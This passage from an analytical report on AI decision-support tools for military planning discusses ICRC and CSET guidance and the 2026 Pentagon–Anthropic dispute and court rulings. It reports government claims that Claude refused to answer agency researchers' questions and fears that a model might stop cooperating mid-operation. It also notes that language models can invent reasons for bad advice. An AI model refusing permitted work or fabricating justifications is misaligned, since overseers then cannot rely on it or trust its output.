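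It calls for particular caution with tools that predict events or recommend courses of action, but it does not ask commanders to avoid decision-support systems. The law obliges commanders to consider information from all available sources, and software may help them do so. Users should be able to understand and challenge an output and compare it with another source, and they should have enough time to think.

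One of its reasons is that a system that merges many steps gives people fewer chances to object. When separate officers identify a vehicle, judge the threat and propose a response, each can object, but when one system does all three, the officer at the end can only accept or reject the result. The experiments on automation bias suggest that he will often accept it.

The demand that users understand the system is hard to apply to learned systems, because even the developers may not know why the system gave a particular answer. A strict reading would rule out large language models for any advice on the use of force. A less strict reading would let an officer use an answer he can check independently, even if he cannot follow how the model reached it. The ICRC's suggestion of comparing outputs with other sources fits the less strict reading, which is probably the only one armed forces would follow.

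*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises commanders deciding whether to switch a system on. It is organized around scope, data and human-machine interaction.

They warn about distribution shift. Models that had predicted supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An aid that forecasts fuel use could fail in the same way at the start of a war, since its records would come almost entirely from exercises. They want extra scrutiny of any system that makes predictions, unless the prediction follows from well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data, as with the path of a missile. By that standard, the fuel forecast lies somewhere in between, because fuel use depends both on the physics of engines and on how drivers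 and commanders behave.

Probasco and colleagues also treat users as part of the scope. A language model that summarizes reports may be safe for a trained intelligence officer, who will notice a missing indicator or an invented fact. A senior commander who gets the same summary may lack the background to notice either. They are especially worried about products sold as an all-purpose assistant that can identify enemy units, write courses of action and send commands to a drone. Users can't tell from a chat window which tasks have been tested.

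They point out that a commander often lacks accurate data even about his own troops. Some units report rarely, while a single sensor elsewhere may send so much that it dominates the data. Nobody can collect thousands of examples of rare events such as uprisings, so they consider ordinary intelligence analysis more valuable in such cases.

They warn that language models may invent reasons for a recommendation, and that these reasons can make people more likely to accept bad advice. They argue that human judgment remains necessary because no amount of data can show for certain what an enemy will do next.

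They mainly recommend that a commander set the time, place and context for using a system and be able to reverse the decision. They compare this to the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship-defense gun that can fire by itself, though crews enable that mode only under strict conditions. Operators would need training and, for lethal decisions, formal qualifications. Units would have their use of the system certified regularly, and a designated officer would record errors in a central file.

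This advice is practical, but it rests mostly on reasoning and comparisons with other safety programs. Probasco and colleagues do not present a trial in which certified units made fewer errors. Armies could run such a trial by certifying some brigades before an exercise and others after it. The central file would be useful even without a trial. If 20 brigades each see one strange forecast a year, they might not notice a pattern that is obvious when their reports are collected in one place.

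The rules and recommendations leave different people in charge of the boundary.

| Rule or advice | Who sets the limits | Does it cover the fuel aid? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Not named in the principle of reliability | Yes, in general terms |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Senior Pentagon officials for most autonomous weapons | No |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | The military user, within the law | Yes, if it uses a purchased model |
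| JSP 936, 2024 | Project teams and responsible senior officers | Yes, in Britain |
| NATO strategy, revised 2024 | NATO and its member states | Yes, in general terms |
| ICRC | States and others that develop or use the system | Only where it informs decisions on force |
| Probasco and colleagues | The commander who uses the system | Yes |

A central office should set the widest scope that its tests support, because commanders seldom have the time or the statisticians to test software themselves. Commanders know their own operations best, and the office cannot foresee all of them, so commanders should be able to narrow that scope but not widen it without new tests. In an emergency, a commander may still decide that an untested tool is better than nothing, but should do so knowing that the tool is untested.

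### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Companies also set limits. Anthropic sells its Claude models with a usage policy, and its conflict with the Pentagon over this policy began during negotiations about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

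Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to accept, and the company refused the day before, according to a later court opinion recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

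The Pentagon's case rests on accountability and reliability. Officials argue that the armed forces must be free to put a tool they have bought to any lawful use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

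The argument about reliability bears more directly on planning. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that officials feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. A staff that has built its planning around a model would have a real problem if the model stopped answering halfway through. An outage or an abstention would cause the same problem, so a staff needs a fallback whichever company supplies the model.

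Anthropic says it considers the two excluded uses unsafe and argues that the government may not punish it for saying so. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the Pentagon went well beyond choosing another supplier. In its latest petition, the company argues that an appeals court ruling in the Pentagon's favor gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

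Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results on them. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the designation under one law was retaliation for the company's public criticism. She called the government's record "slim" and found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology works. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

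On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that this law concerns what a company does, not why. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the Pentagon considers necessary. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, requires malicious intent.

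On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

Two days after the government's filing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much broader than the two exceptions in the accounts of the negotiations. If Michael is right, the terms could exclude a good deal of planning software, but if the only restrictions are the two that Anthropic describes, they would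 hardly affect planning.

The Pentagon has continued to work with OpenAI, even though the company says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic is at least partly about who interprets and enforces the limits. The ban on automated decisions could matter to planners, but a decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, so the ban would apply only if that person's approval had become a formality.

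Neither side's preferred wording can replace a tested scope. Using the fuel aid in January would be lawful, and company policy is unlikely to forbid it, but its forecasts might still be wrong. "Any lawful use" gives soldiers permission without specifying where the software works, and a company's list of forbidden uses has the same gap for everything not on it. Developers often know a model's weaknesses better than their customers do, so a contract could usefully require them to hand over their test results, whatever uses the two sides agree to permit.

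The removal of Claude also shows how long a withdrawal can take. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for it passed on September 2. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that officials still had classified work to move. A brigade that finds a fault in its fuel aid cannot wait six months for a replacement. It needs the planning tables, and supply officers who have used them recently enough to take over the same day.
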